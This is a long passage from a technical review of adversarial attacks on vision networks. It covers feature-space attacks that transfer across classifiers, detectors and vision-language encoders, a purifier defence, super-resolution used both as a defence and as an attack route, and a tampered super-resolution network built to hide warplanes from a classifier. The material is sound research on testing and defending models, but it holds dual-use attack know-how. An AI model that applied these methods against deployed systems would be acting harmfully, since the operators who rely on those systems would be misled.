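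Multiplying a layer's features by a constant $c$ cannot make a peak less dominant within that layer. Every entry of the Gram matrix changes by the factor $c^2$ and the layer's style loss by $c^4$, so the same image minimises this loss, and $R(f)$ does not change. The scaling can, however, change the balance between the parts of the objective. With $c=0.001$, the style loss of a layer shrinks by a factor of $10^{12}$ and the content loss by a factor of $10^6$. Li and colleagues also gave the style loss a weight of $10^{12}$, which exactly offsets the first factor but leaves the content loss a million times smaller. They scaled only the conv3 and conv4 groups, so any other layer in the style loss would gain weight relative to them.

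The ordinary ResNet may therefore fail partly because the terms of its loss are badly balanced. Residual connections could also cause this, since responses that grow with depth give the deeper layers a larger share of the total. Nakano's grid search did not make the ordinary ResNet work, which counts against the idea, but a small search may not cover changes of this size. A direct test would be to use the layer weights of He and colleagues with an unsmoothed ResNet and check whether its pictures improve.

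### Changing how the search represents the image

Mordvintsev and colleagues got good style transfer from a classifier that had previously failed at it, without changing its weights or architecture. The usual method adjusts the colour of each pixel. They instead adjusted the strengths of waves ranging from coarse to fine, and used an inverse Fourier transform to turn these into an image at every step.

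The same images can be written as pixels or as a sum of waves, so the choice between them changes the path to a low loss but not the lowest loss possible. A step in pixel space treats neighbouring pixels as separate variables, although their colours are strongly correlated in natural images. Changing the strength of one wave changes the whole image. Mordvintsev and colleagues explain that a new representation can make the optimisation easier and can also change which solution the search is likely to reach.

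Their program also applied random transformations, such as small shifts, rotations and changes of size, before each pass through the classifier. Nakano suggested that these weaken non-robust features, because a rotation may destroy a brittle pattern, while a floppy ear still looks like an ear. E-LPIPS uses random transformations for a similar purpose. The result shows that features from an ordinary, non-VGG classifier can be good enough for style transfer. Because the program used both the waves and the transformations, finding out which made the difference would require running it with each change alone.

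### Later tests

AlexNet helps separate the two main explanations because it has no residual connections. In *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis*, Rojas-Gomez, Yeh and colleagues (2021) found that adversarial training improves style transfer with AlexNet, which suggests that residual connections are not the whole problem. They matched the means and correlations of the photograph's features to those of the artwork's features, then turned the result into a picture with a trained decoder, repeating both steps at three layers.

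They paired each of 75 photographs with each of 100 artworks, for 7,500 pairs. Adversarial training lowered the style loss between the output image and the artwork, measured with a VGG-19, from 1.694 to 1.186. SSIM between the output and the photograph rose from 0.226 to 0.259, so the stronger style did not reduce content preservation. A VGG-19 version of the method, which used five layers instead of three and an extra step to preserve shapes, had a style loss of 1.223 and an SSIM of 0.459.

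Rojas-Gomez and colleagues also showed that decoders reconstruct images more accurately from robust features. For AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer, PSNR rose from 15.06 to 17.23 decibels. Gatys and colleagues' method has no decoder, so part of the improvement may not apply to it. Still, adversarial training evidently does more than compensate for residual connections.

*Stylized Adversarial Defense* (2020) repeats Nakano's comparison with a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 and again finds that adversarial training improves the pictures, though it only shows examples. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) gives indirect evidence that VGG resembles robust networks. Perturbations computed on VGG's features transfer to other networks better than those computed on an ordinary ResNet-50's features, and adversarially training the ResNet makes its perturbations transfer better.

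The entropy explanation has also been tested outside style transfer. In *Do better ImageNet classifiers assess perceptual similarity better?*, Kumar, Houlsby and colleagues (2022) scored hundreds of classifiers on the forced-choice questions of Zhang and colleagues. Removing the residual connections from their ResNets raised entropy, almost to its maximum in the 50-layer version, but did not improve agreement with people's answers. Low entropy is therefore not a general defect of ResNet features, though it may still matter for style transfer.

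Ordinary ResNets also did well on these questions. ResNet-50 matched 68.2 per cent of human votes and ResNet-200 matched 67.6, compared with 67.0 for VGG in the original tests. The networks were not trained at the same image size, so the small differences mean little, but ResNets are clearly not much worse than VGG at judging similarity. Distances based on Gram matrices did slightly better than distances that compare features position by position, scoring 69.5 per cent against 69.1 for a six-layer ResNet.

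ResNet features, like LatentLPIPS, can therefore rank finished pictures well and still be poor to optimise against. Non-robust features could explain this, because they give the optimiser misleading directions. Peaks or bad scaling could also explain it, because they make the useful directions hard to follow.

Adversarial training is therefore sufficient but not necessary to repair a ResNet, as Nakano suspected, since smoothing and scaling work without it. Residual connections clearly do harm in random networks, but the entropy figures make the mechanism look more certain than it is. To separate the explanations, someone could train ResNets with and without residual connections, each by ordinary and by adversarial training, and balance the layer weights the same way in all of them. If the ordinary ResNet then worked, scale would have been the main problem. If it still failed, measuring both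 $R(f)$ and entropy in every network would show which better predicts picture quality.

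## How attacks on VGG features carry over to other vision tasks

VGG's features suit style transfer better than those of most classifiers, and they are also an unusually good starting point for attacks on other networks. Naseer, Khan and colleagues (2018) turned the perceptual loss into such an attack in *Task-generalizable Adversarial Attack based on Perceptual Metric*. They perturbed a photograph to move its VGG features as far as possible from the originals, then fed the result to classifiers, object detectors and segmentation networks. The attacker needs VGG's public weights, but no labels and no knowledge of the target network or its task.

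### The perceptual loss as an attack

The attack uses PGD to increase the content loss, which Naseer and colleagues computed at conv3_3, the third convolution in VGG-16's third block. An earlier study had found that perturbations computed on VGG transfer well, and attacking several layers at once took more computation without notably raising the success rate.

The search starts from the photograph plus random noise and takes up to 100 steps. The method is simpler than FDA, the attack by Ganeshan and colleagues that ruined image captions by disrupting every layer.

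### Transfer between classifiers

The main test used 1,000 ImageNet images from a 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. The table shows the accuracy of seven classifiers on images with perturbations computed on VGG-16, with a budget of 16/255. FGSM, MI-FGSM and DIM are label attacks. FGSM takes a single step, MI-FGSM accumulates the gradients of earlier steps, and DIM also randomly resizes and pads the image so that the perturbation does not depend on exact pixel positions.

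| Target network | Clean | FGSM | MI-FGSM | DIM | Feature attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 95.3% | 30.1% | 16.9% | 12.9% | 5.1% |
| Inception-v4 | 97.7% | 34.0% | 18.7% | 15.2% | 6.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 96.1% | 36.6% | 24.9% | 20.6% | 15.6% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2 | 100.0% | 42.2% | 26.1% | 19.7% | 13.6% |
| Inception-v3, adversarially trained | 94.3% | 48.8% | 38.8% | 31.6% | 27.7% |
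| Inception-v3, trained on perturbations from several networks | 90.2% | 53.5% | 42.5% | 32.1% | 54.2% |
| Inception-ResNet-v2, trained on perturbations from several networks | 96.9% | 72.8% | 64.2% | 56.3% | 75.3% |

The feature attack did the most damage to the ordinarily trained networks in the table. Its perturbations were no larger than those of FGSM, which moves every pixel by the full 16 levels, so the difference must come from their direction. The feature attack also ran for 100 steps, while MI-FGSM and DIM ran for 10, but those two had already reached their full effect within 10 steps.

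It also caused more serious errors. The correct class was among Inception-v3's top five predictions for only 10.2 per cent of images, compared with 35.5 per cent after DIM. Ganeshan and colleagues also found that label attacks often replace the true class with a similar one.

In the last two rows, MI-FGSM and DIM did more damage than the feature attack. Naseer and colleagues suggest that these attacks benefit from information about the classifier's decisions, which the feature attack does not use.

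The feature attack was not always the stronger one on small images either. For these tests, Naseer and colleagues computed the perturbations on small classifiers instead of VGG-16 and tested them on small residual networks. On handwritten digits, the feature attack lowered accuracy from 98.9 to 23.5 per cent, while MI-FGSM lowered it to 48.2. On CIFAR-10, MI-FGSM lowered accuracy to 16.6 per cent and the feature attack to 24.0. Neither attack worked on the adversarially trained classifiers of Mądry and colleagues, whose accuracy fell by less than a percentage point under the feature attack.

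### Detection and segmentation

Naseer and colleagues then applied the attack to RetinaNet, which draws boxes around objects, and SegNet-Basic, which assigns a class such as road or pedestrian to every pixel of a driving scene. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness*, a later paper by several of the same researchers, added Mask R-CNN, which draws both boxes and outlines around objects, but still used only VGG-16 for the attack.

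| System and score | Clean | Budget 8/255 | Budget 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegNet-Basic, pixels labelled correctly | 79.7% | 52.5% | 32.6% |
| RetinaNet, boxes | 53.8 | 22.8 | 5.2 |
| Mask R-CNN, boxes | 59.5 | 31.8 | 9.7 |
| Mask R-CNN, outlines | 56.8 | 29.4 | 8.8 |

The detection scores are mean average precision (mAP), which is higher when a system finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. Here, a detection counts as correct if the area it shares with the true object is at least half of the total area the two cover.

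RetinaNet and Mask R-CNN normally build on a ResNet rather than VGG, so the perturbations had to carry over to a different architecture with different weights, as well as to a new task. This is a harder test than the captioning experiment, where the target had inherited the attacked classifier's weights.

These figures lack a comparison with random noise of the same size, so they don't show how much of the damage comes from sensitivity to any perturbation. The later paper compares the attack with CDA, which trains a separate network to generate perturbations. CDA networks trained against a ResNet-152 lowered Mask R-CNN's box score to between 8.1 and 16.8 at 16/255, depending on their training images. VGG is a convenient source for attacks that carry over to other tasks, but a ResNet-152 can also be used.

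### Why perturbed features cause errors elsewhere

Naseer and colleagues attribute the transfer to the common practice of building detectors and segmentation systems on networks trained on ImageNet. A perturbation that disrupts the general features of these networks should harm any system that relies on similar features. A label attack instead follows the gradient of one classifier's final decision, which depends more on that classifier's own weights and classes.

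The evidence comes from two label attacks computed on Inception-v3 and tested on Inception-v4. As the plain iterative attack took more steps, it caused a smaller feature distance and fooled Inception-v4 less often. MI-FGSM kept the distance large and continued to transfer. Two attacks show only a correlation, but the feature attack, which increases the distance directly, transferred better to ordinarily trained networks. This makes it more plausible that the feature distance is a cause of transfer.

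### Why VGG is such a good source

Naseer and colleagues point out that perturbations computed on VGG transferred best, even though VGG is a relatively weak classifier. On the competition images, VGG-19 was 85.5 per cent accurate, while the other ordinarily trained networks scored at least 95 per cent.

Both the source network and the attack objective affect how well an attack transfers. MI-FGSM lowered Inception-ResNet-v2's accuracy to 52.5 per cent when computed on Inception-v3, 54.8 on ResNet-152, and 26.1 on VGG-16. Changing from MI-FGSM to the feature attack on VGG-16 lowered it further, to 13.6.

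The supplement to *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* links VGG's advantage to the earlier finding that its first layers are about as robust as those of an adversarially trained ResNet. It argues that perturbations computed on such features are better at destroying the non-robust features that other networks depend on. Adversarial training makes a ResNet-50's perturbations transfer better, which supports this link.

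Attacking a robust layer also destroys non-robust features, possibly because faint noise barely changes the layer's output, so the attack has to build larger, more coherent patterns that overwrite the fine ones other networks use. This explanation fits the published pictures, in which perturbations computed on the adversarially trained ResNet look like meaningful structures painted into the photograph rather than noise.

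*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* compares layers of VGG, AlexNet and SqueezeNet and finds that perturbations from VGG's conv3_3 transfer best, although VGG's earliest layers are more robust. The paper suggests that the early layers hold only simple features, while the deepest are too specific to the classifier's labels. A conv3_3 response depends on a patch of 40 by 40 pixels, large enough to contain a texture or a small part of an object. A good source layer may therefore need features that are fairly robust and complex enough for other networks to share.

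VGG may also be easier to attack. Naseer and colleagues remark that Inception and ResNet features did not move far enough within the budget for this type of attack. The gradient may be part of the problem. *A Survey on Transferability of Adversarial Examples Across Deep Neural Networks* (Gu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that modify the substitute network to improve transfer, for example by removing its nonlinear steps or emphasising its shortcuts when computing the gradient. If such changes help, poor transfer from an ordinary ResNet does not prove that its features differ from those of other networks.

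Ilyas and colleagues' explanation, that classifiers share brittle patterns, fits the evidence less well. VGG learned less than other architectures from a ResNet-50's perturbations, yet perturbations from VGG fool ResNets. Transfer can be stronger in one direction than the other, as it was between super-resolution networks, so similarity between two networks cannot fully explain it.

### A network that removes perturbations

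*A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* also uses the feature attack to build a defence. Ordinary adversarial training changes the weights of one system, so it must be repeated for every new system. This defence instead trains a separate network, the purifier $P$, to clean an image before any other system processes it.

At each training step, the feature attack perturbs a batch of clean photographs $x$ to give $x'$. The purifier tries to recover the originals by minimising

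$$\|\phi_k(P(x'))-\phi_k(x)\|_1+0.01\,\|P(x')-x\|_2+0.005\,\mathcal{L}_{GAN}.$$

The first term is a perceptual loss on the VGG features $\phi_k$ (the paper averages the absolute differences), and $\mathcal{L}_{GAN}$ is a GAN loss that restores fine texture. The same feature distance is used to create the perturbations and to train the purifier to remove them. Training did not produce a useful result without the perceptual term. The purifier has no shortcut from its input to its output, because a shortcut could let the perturbation through.

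Training took 28 hours on four graphics cards with 25,000 unlabelled photographs, whereas adversarially training a ResNet-152 on ImageNet took 52 hours on 128 cards.

The purifier was tested on CDA perturbations, which it had not seen in training. The table shows results for CDA networks trained on ImageNet images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255. The classifier is the last one in the earlier table.

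| System | Clean | Clean, with purifier | Attacked | Attacked, with purifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier, accuracy | 97.8% | 95.6% | 30.9% | 96.0% |
| Mask R-CNN, boxes | 59.9 | 54.4 | 8.1 | 50.3 |
| Mask R-CNN, outlines | 56.8 | 51.3 | 7.3 | 47.3 |

One purifier protected all these tasks without further training, but it lowered Mask R-CNN's scores on clean images by about five points. It reduced the success rate of a stronger attack, computed jointly on four classifiers, to 31.9 per cent. The paper's abstract compares this with 82.6 per cent for an earlier defence, but the rate for the best earlier defence in the paper's table was 74.5 per cent.

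In all these tests, the attacker ignored the purifier. The researchers also simulated an attacker who knows how they trained the purifier but doesn't have its weights. This attacker trains a similar purifier and attacks through it with BPDA, a method that runs a defence normally but replaces its gradient with a simple approximation. The attack succeeded on 19.6 per cent of images for Inception-ResNet-v2, compared with 74.2 per cent for the ordinary attack without a purifier.

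In the hardest test, reported in the supplement, the attacker had access to the purifier, and the defender made a random change to each image before purifying it. ResNet-152 was 63.0 per cent accurate under attack, compared with 0.7 per cent without the purifier and 55.7 per cent for an adversarially trained ResNet-152.

That result probably overstates the protection. The attack ran for only ten steps and had to produce a randomly chosen wrong class, which is harder than producing any wrong class. The purifier is also a neural network, so an attacker with its weights could use its exact gradient, averaged over many random changes. Its training does not prepare it for such an attack, because the training perturbations target only VGG. The purifier's designers also ran these adaptive tests themselves.

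### Encoders shared by many systems

Many newer vision systems start from an encoder, a large pretrained network that turns images into features. Two examples are DINOv2, which learned from unlabelled images, and CLIP, which learned by matching images with text. Developers often leave the encoder's weights unchanged and train only a small component for their own task, so an attack on one encoder can affect many systems that use it.

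Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025), in *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, attacked such encoders without labels. For an encoder $f$, they look for a perturbation $\delta$ that solves

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \cos\big(f(x+\delta)-\mu,\ f(x)-\mu\big),$$

where $\mu$ is the average feature vector over a set of training images. Subtracting it matters because some encoders' features are not centred on zero, so their raw angles are less informative. The attack used 50 PGD steps and a limit of 8/255. Pulfer and colleagues also fixed the PSNR at 40 decibels, which means a typical change of about 2.5 brightness levels.

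The table shows the effect on the smallest DINOv2 encoder, with separate heads added for classification and segmentation. The segmentation score measures the overlap between predicted and true regions, where 100 is a perfect match.

| Target of the attack | Classification accuracy | Segmentation score |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 96.3% | 81.4 |
| Encoder features | 0.1% | 11.6 |
| Classification output | 0.0% | 19.8 |
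| Segmentation output | 40.6% | 9.2 |

Attacking the features harmed classification and segmentation almost as much as attacking each task directly. Pulfer and colleagues conclude that attacks on one task have limited effect on others. This is true of the segmentation attack, which left classification at 40.6 per cent, but the classification attack harmed segmentation nearly as much as the feature attack did.

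Attacks did similar damage to other systems. CLIP's accuracy at classifying ImageNet-type pictures fell from 56.0 to 0.03 per cent. PaliGemma, which describes pictures and answers questions about them, combines an encoder called SigLIP with a much larger language model. Attacking SigLIP alone lowered PaliGemma's caption score (CIDEr) from 131.4 to 16.4. Accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell only from 95.9 to 76.0 per cent, probably because a language model can guess many of these answers without the picture.

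In all these cases, the attacker had the exact encoder that the system used, so the perturbations carried over between tasks without having to carry over between encoders.

### Different encoders and further training

Transfer between encoders is less reliable. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) points out that an attacker's substitute may differ from the target's encoder in its training data or in the size of the patches it divides an image into. Pulfer and colleagues tested transfer among 18 encoders and found that it was rare and followed no clear pattern. It was more likely between encoders of different sizes from the same family, but it wasn't guaranteed even then.

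*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result for LLaVA, a language model that answers questions about images. In tests of LLaVA with several encoders hardened against attack, perturbations transferred well among the CLIP-based versions but poorly between different groups of encoders, even though all versions shared the same language model. However, *Adversarial Attacks on Foundational Vision Models* (Inkawhich, McDonald and Luley, 2023) reports that attacks computed on CLIP also work on DINOv2. Those attacks were designed to make a system treat familiar images as unfamiliar, or the reverse, which may be easier than disrupting a specific task.

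Further training can also stop attacks computed on a public encoder from working on a system built on it. Pulfer and colleagues computed perturbations on three published encoders, then used them to attack fine-tuned versions of those encoders on a ten-class set of photographs. LoRA fine-tuning keeps the original weights and adds a small number of new ones, while full fine-tuning changes all the original weights. The table gives classification accuracy under attack.

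| Published encoder | No fine-tuning | LoRA | Full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 0.2% | 10.4% | 92.4% |
| MAE | 6.2% | 15.6% | 87.3% |
| MSN | 9.9% | 14.0% | 84.5% |

In Pulfer and colleagues' experiment, LoRA gave little protection and full fine-tuning gave a lot. But Ganeshan and colleagues' captioning model remained almost as vulnerable as before, even after long training of all its weights. The experiments used different architectures and attacks, and Pulfer and colleagues' perturbations may have been smaller, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning is enough.

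Liu, Liang and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging the Task Gap* that adversarial attacks transferred weakly between CLIP and DenseCLIP, a detector fine-tuned from CLIP. Both models used a ResNet-50 encoder, and the perturbation budget was 8/255. The researchers measured detection by mAP and CLIP by how often it ranked the correct caption first for an image.

| Perturbation computed on | DenseCLIP, detection | CLIP, correct caption first |
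|---|---|---|
| No attack | 24.0 | 46.2% |
| CLIP | 20.3 | 0.1% |
| DenseCLIP | 0.0 | 42.1% |
| Both, at the same time | 0.0 | 39.1% |
| Both, one after the other | 5.1 | 0.2% |

Liu and colleagues write in their abstract that perturbations from detectors often transfer better than those from CLIP. The table does not support this for ordinary PGD, since the attack on DenseCLIP lowered CLIP's score by 9 per cent, while the attack on CLIP lowered DenseCLIP's by 15 per cent.

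They attribute the weak transfer to conflicting gradients. The direction that harms detection often differs from the one that harms caption matching. When an attacker follows both gradients at once, the detector's gradient dominates, and CLIP is hardly affected. Their method avoids this by attacking DenseCLIP first with 6/255 of the perturbation budget, then CLIP with the remaining 2/255.

### Budgets, preprocessing and failed attacks

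Whether an attack appears to transfer can depend on its perturbation budget. Liu and colleagues' two-stage attack lowered DenseCLIP's score by 15 per cent with a budget of 2/255 for each network, and by 79 per cent with 6/255 for DenseCLIP and 2/255 for CLIP. The attack on VGG features also did far more damage to detectors at 16/255 than at 8/255, so results at different budgets are not directly comparable.

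Preprocessing can also be an obstacle, but its effect depends on the attack. With JPEG compression, RetinaNet's score under the VGG attack at 8/255 fell slightly further, from 22.8 to between 19.1 and 20.7. Total variation minimisation, a smoothing method, raised the score under attack to 32.2 but lowered the score on clean images from 53.8 to 42.8. By contrast, Pulfer and colleagues acknowledge that their perturbations do not survive resizing or flipping. They did not design the attack to withstand these transformations, but an attacker could include them in the gradient calculation.

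A failed transfer doesn't show that the target is robust, because a perturbation computed differently or on another substitute might still work. Gu and colleagues describe a way to check this, using the ratio between the loss caused by a transferred perturbation and the loss caused by one computed on the target itself. A low ratio can mean that the target is fragile but the substitute was a poor guide. DenseCLIP, for example, lost 15 per cent of its score to the CLIP perturbation and all of it to a direct attack.

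A single perturbation may work on both systems even when ordinary attacks fail to transfer. Ordinary attacks seemed to transfer poorly between CLIP and DenseCLIP, but the two-stage attack found perturbations within the same budget that badly damaged the performance of both. This attack needed the weights of both networks, so it is weaker evidence of what an attacker with only CLIP could do.

Poor transfer may still not protect a defender, because an attacker can use several substitute networks at once. *A Self-supervised Approach for Adversarial Robustness* gives an example with a classifier protected by adversarial training and JPEG compression. The strongest attack succeeded in 37 to 56 per cent of cases when computed on one of four other networks, and in 83 per cent when computed on all four together.

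Poor transfer can also be useful for defence. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) finds that ALIGN, another network trained on images and text, can resist perturbations computed on CLIP, and uses this resistance to train a more robust CLIP. The paper calls this "proxy" robustness. It does not show that ALIGN would resist an attack on its own weights.

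## Super-resolution as a step before classification

Many imaging systems enlarge a picture before a classifier or detector processes it, for example in satellite reconnaissance, medical imaging and industrial inspection. Researchers have proposed this step as a defence, because enlarging an attacked image can disrupt the perturbation. Others have shown that an attacker can also mislead the classifier through this step, by perturbing the small image or tampering with the super-resolution network.

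### Enlarging an image to remove a perturbation

*Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (Mustafa, Khan and colleagues, 2019) describes a two-step method for cleaning an image. A wavelet filter first splits the image into coarse and fine patterns and shrinks the weak ones, which are more likely to be noise. EDSR, one of the networks that Choi and colleagues attacked, then doubles the image's width and height, and the classifier receives the larger version. Neither EDSR nor the classifier needs retraining.

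Their explanation is that natural photographs occupy a small part of the space of all possible images, and that a perturbation pushes an image out of it. EDSR learned to produce natural-looking photographs, so its output should fall back within that part. To test this, they trained a network to tell clean images from attacked ones, and it was 99.6 per cent accurate. After EDSR enlarged the attacked images, the network labelled about 91 per cent of them as clean. This is weaker support than it seems, because the network learned to recognise the traces of particular attacks, and EDSR could erase those traces without making the image natural in any broader sense.

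The table gives the accuracy of Inception-v3 on the 1,000 images from the 2017 competition on adversarial attacks. Iterative FGSM repeats the single-step attack in small steps, and Carlini–Wagner searches for a very small perturbation that changes the label. The single-step attack had a budget of 10/255 and the iterative FGSM variants 16/255. In every column but the last, the attacker knew the classifier but not the defence. "Pixel repetition" means enlarging the image by copying each pixel into a block of four.

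| Attack | No defence | Pixel repetition | EDSR | Wavelet filter and EDSR | Both, known to the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.9% | 94.9% | 90.4% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
| FGSM, one step | 23.1% | 52.9% | 69.8% | 70.1% | 36.0% |
| Iterative FGSM | 10.1% | 86.4% | 89.7% | 90.1% | 30.7% |
| MI-FGSM | 1.4% | 81.4% | 89.4% | 89.8% | 30.6% |
| Carlini–Wagner | 0.3% | 82.5% | 90.5% | 90.7% | not tested |
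| MI-FGSM with random resizing | 0.6% | 16.1% | 26.1% | 28.7% | not tested |

The defence restores most of the lost accuracy when the attacker doesn't account for it. It also outperformed JPEG compression and three other input-cleaning methods. But enlarging the image by repeating pixels, which adds no detail and uses no model of natural photographs, recovers nearly as much accuracy under ordinary iterative attacks. Those perturbations are fitted to the classifier's normal input size, so resizing alone may disrupt them. When Mustafa and colleagues shrank the enlarged images back before classification, accuracy under iterative FGSM was at most 45.9 per cent. EDSR's own contribution is clearest against the one-step attack, where accuracy is 17 points higher than with pixel repetition.

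*Super-Efficient Super Resolution for Fast Adversarial Defense at the Edge* (2021) says the method has little effect on clean images, which such defences often degrade. But the table shows a five-point loss in accuracy on clean images, and the loss grows steeply with the enlargement factor. On images that Inception-v3 had classified correctly, accuracy was 97.2 per cent after doubling, 79.0 after tripling and 59.2 after quadrupling. Doubling therefore seems to be about the limit for using this classifier without a large loss in accuracy.

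### When the attacker knows about the enlargement

When the attacker accounts for the filter and EDSR in computing the attack, accuracy under iterative FGSM falls from 90.1 to 30.7 per cent. EDSR defends poorly in this setting because it is itself easy to attack, as Choi and colleagues showed.

Even 30.7 per cent probably overstates the defence's robustness. MI-FGSM with random resizing, which has the same budget and uses no knowledge of the defence, lowers the figure to 28.7 per cent. An attacker with full knowledge could also use that attack, so the informed attacks in the table are not the strongest available.

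Mustafa and colleagues instead cite the drop as a sign that the defence does more than hide the gradient from the attacker, since a defence that only hid the gradient might look equally strong against informed and uninformed attackers. They also report that attacks built to get past gradient-hiding defences did little, with accuracy falling by only 8.9 per cent under PGD at 8/255, and conclude that the method works equally well whether or not the attacker knows about it.

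Their own figures contradict this conclusion. A single informed step with a budget of 5/255 had already lowered accuracy to 49.5 per cent. PGD with a budget of 8/255 can make larger changes and take many steps, so it should lower accuracy at least as much. The smaller drop suggests that the attack was badly suited to the defence. The attack averaged gradients over random transformations, but the defence contains none.

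Other defences have also lost most of their apparent strength under attacks designed for them. *Evaluating the Robustness of the “Ensemble Everything Everywhere” Defense* (2024) attacks a later defence for classifiers and reduces its accuracy to 11 per cent on CIFAR-10 and 14 per cent on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes.

Mustafa and colleagues also added super-resolved versions of attacked images to a classifier's training set during adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of about 5/255, accuracy under PGD was 6.0 per cent for an ordinary classifier, 7.8 per cent after adversarial training alone and 10.2 per cent with the super-resolved images added. *Game Theory for Adversarial Attacks and Defenses* (2021) reported 6.1, 8.2 and 10.4 per cent for the same three cases with a smaller classifier. Both papers found a gain, but even their best classifiers misclassified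 about nine in ten attacked images. Mustafa and colleagues created their training perturbations with the one-step attack, which may explain why they gained so little against PGD.

### Perturbations that take effect after enlargement

The attacks of Choi and colleagues only degrade the enlarged image. *When deep fool meets deep prior* (2018) describes attacks that perturb a small image $x$ by $\delta$ so that its enlarged version misleads a later program, with one attack each for style transfer, classification and captioning. If $f$ is the super-resolution network and $g$ the later program, the attacker wants $g(f(x+\delta))$ to be wrong. The perturbed small image remains largely usable, so someone who inspects it or processes it without enlarging it may notice nothing.

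Ohayon and colleagues later used the same arrangement to change the apparent gender and age of restored faces. Such an attack normally requires the weights of both $f$ and $g$, because its gradient is computed through both.

*Adversarial Images Against Super-Resolution Convolutional Neural Networks for Free* (Rajabi, Abbasi and colleagues, 2022) examines whether an attacker can craft a perturbation without the super-resolution network. The motive is privacy. People may post small pictures of themselves believing that face-recognition software cannot use them, but the software's operator can enlarge the pictures first. A perturbation that survives the enlargement would protect the person in the picture. That person is the "attacker" here, and knows neither the super-resolution network nor the face-recognition network.

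They used a small ten-class VGG classifier to compute one-step perturbations for images of 56 by 56 pixels. CAR, a super-resolution network, enlarged the perturbed images fourfold, and a ResNet-101 trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes classified the results. The ResNet had correctly classified all 300 test images when they were enlarged without perturbation. It misclassified 88.8 per cent of them with a perturbation budget of 0.01, or about 2.5 brightness levels, and 95.8 per cent with a budget of 0.03.

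This seems to conflict with Mustafa and colleagues' results, possibly because the two experiments start with images of different sizes. Mustafa and colleagues start with an image of the classifier's usual size and double it. Rajabi and colleagues perturb a very small image, which CAR then enlarges to the usual size. One perturbed pixel affects at least sixteen pixels of the enlarged image, so the pattern reaching the classifier is coarser and may be harder to remove.

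The high error rates may also be partly due to the difficulty of the task. In a related test, the ResNet recognised only 39 per cent of clean images that CAR had enlarged fourfold, so it may have been only narrowly right even on the images it classified correctly. Rajabi and colleagues did not test random noise of the same size, and they list whether it survives as an open question.

Their experiment with adversarially trained classifiers shows more clearly how enlargement affects a perturbation. They computed perturbations on full-size images, shrank the images and enlarged them again. With the smaller of two budgets, the perturbations fooled the classifier on 33.5 per cent of images before resizing, 31.4 per cent after resizing by a factor of 2 and 27.6 per cent after resizing by a factor of 4, so most of the effect survived.

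### A super-resolution network with altered weights

All of these attacks change an image. According to *Adversarial Robustness in Unsupervised Machine Learning*, so did every attack on super-resolution published by 2023. *The Double-Edged Sword of Data-Driven Super-Resolution*, by Duba-Sullivan, Young and Reid of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, describes an attack called AdvSR. The attacker cannot change the images but can alter the network before someone installs it, perhaps through a compromised download site or a contractor who fine-tunes the network.

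Earlier work put backdoors into super-resolution networks. A backdoored network behaves normally unless its input contains a trigger, a pattern the attacker chose. An AdvSR network needs no trigger and misleads the classifier whenever the picture shows a certain kind of object.

The tampered network still learns to enlarge images well. Its training loss includes the mean absolute pixel error and a perceptual loss on VGG features, weighted by 0.01 to bring it to a similar scale. Another term rewards the network when a particular classifier mislabels one class of object and labels all others correctly. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues chose warplanes as the class to hide and tractor trailers as the false label. They used YOLOv11 as the classifier, adapted to either 5 or 20 classes, nearly all of them vehicles.

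They tampered with three networks that enlarge images by a factor of 2: SRCNN (an early, simple design), EDSR, and SwinIR (a transformer). For comparison, they fine-tuned a clean copy of each on the pixel and perceptual losses alone. Each cell in the table gives the clean network's result first and the tampered network's second.

| Network and number of classes | PSNR | LPIPS | Warplanes labelled as trailers | Warplanes given any wrong label | Accuracy on other classes |
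|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SRCNN, 5 | 26.59 → 25.99 dB | 0.15 → 0.26 | 4% → 82% | 4% → 82% | 98.5% → 97.0% |
| EDSR, 5 | 27.50 → 26.31 dB | 0.13 → 0.21 | 4% → 68% | 4% → 68% | 98.0% → 97.5% |
| SwinIR, 5 | 27.34 → 27.59 dB | 0.12 → 0.14 | 4% → 80% | 4% → 80% | 98.0% → 98.0% |
| SRCNN, 20 | 26.12 → 23.44 dB | 0.15 → 0.35 | 0% → 24% | 12% → 40% | 89.9% → 84.7% |
| EDSR, 20 | 26.85 → 20.33 dB | 0.13 → 0.48 | 0% → 14% | 10% → 34% | 90.1% → 87.8% |
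| SwinIR, 20 | 26.05 → 20.57 dB | 0.12 → 0.51 | 0% → 26% | 10% → 60% | 90.3% → 85.4% |

With five classes, the tampered SwinIR has slightly better PSNR than the clean one and an LPIPS distance only 0.02 higher, yet it hides four out of five warplanes. Someone who checked only the usual quality scores would have no reason to reject it.

Those scores are averages over all 250 test images, of which only 50 show warplanes. If the network degraded only the warplane images, an average rise of 0.02 would mean a rise of 0.10 for those images, from about 0.12 to 0.22. The published examples still look good, with faint artefacts along edges and in plain backgrounds, but separate scores for the warplanes would be more informative.

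With 20 classes, the attack is much less precise and easier to notice. SwinIR's output loses 5.5 decibels, its colours are visibly distorted, and only 26 per cent of warplanes get the intended label. The damage must extend well beyond the warplanes, because changes to one class in twenty could not raise the average LPIPS distance from 0.12 to 0.51. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues suggest that the larger classifier may be more robust, or that the parts of the training objective are harder to balance when the hidden class makes up a smaller share of the images.

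The experiment included only 50 warplanes, so a result of 80 per cent is compatible with a true rate of about 67 to 89 per cent. Duba-Sullivan and colleagues tested only one pair of classes and one type of classifier, the same one they had used in training. They did not test whether a tampered network would also mislead a classifier unknown to the attacker, or whether the effect would survive any defence.

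### Similar features, different labels

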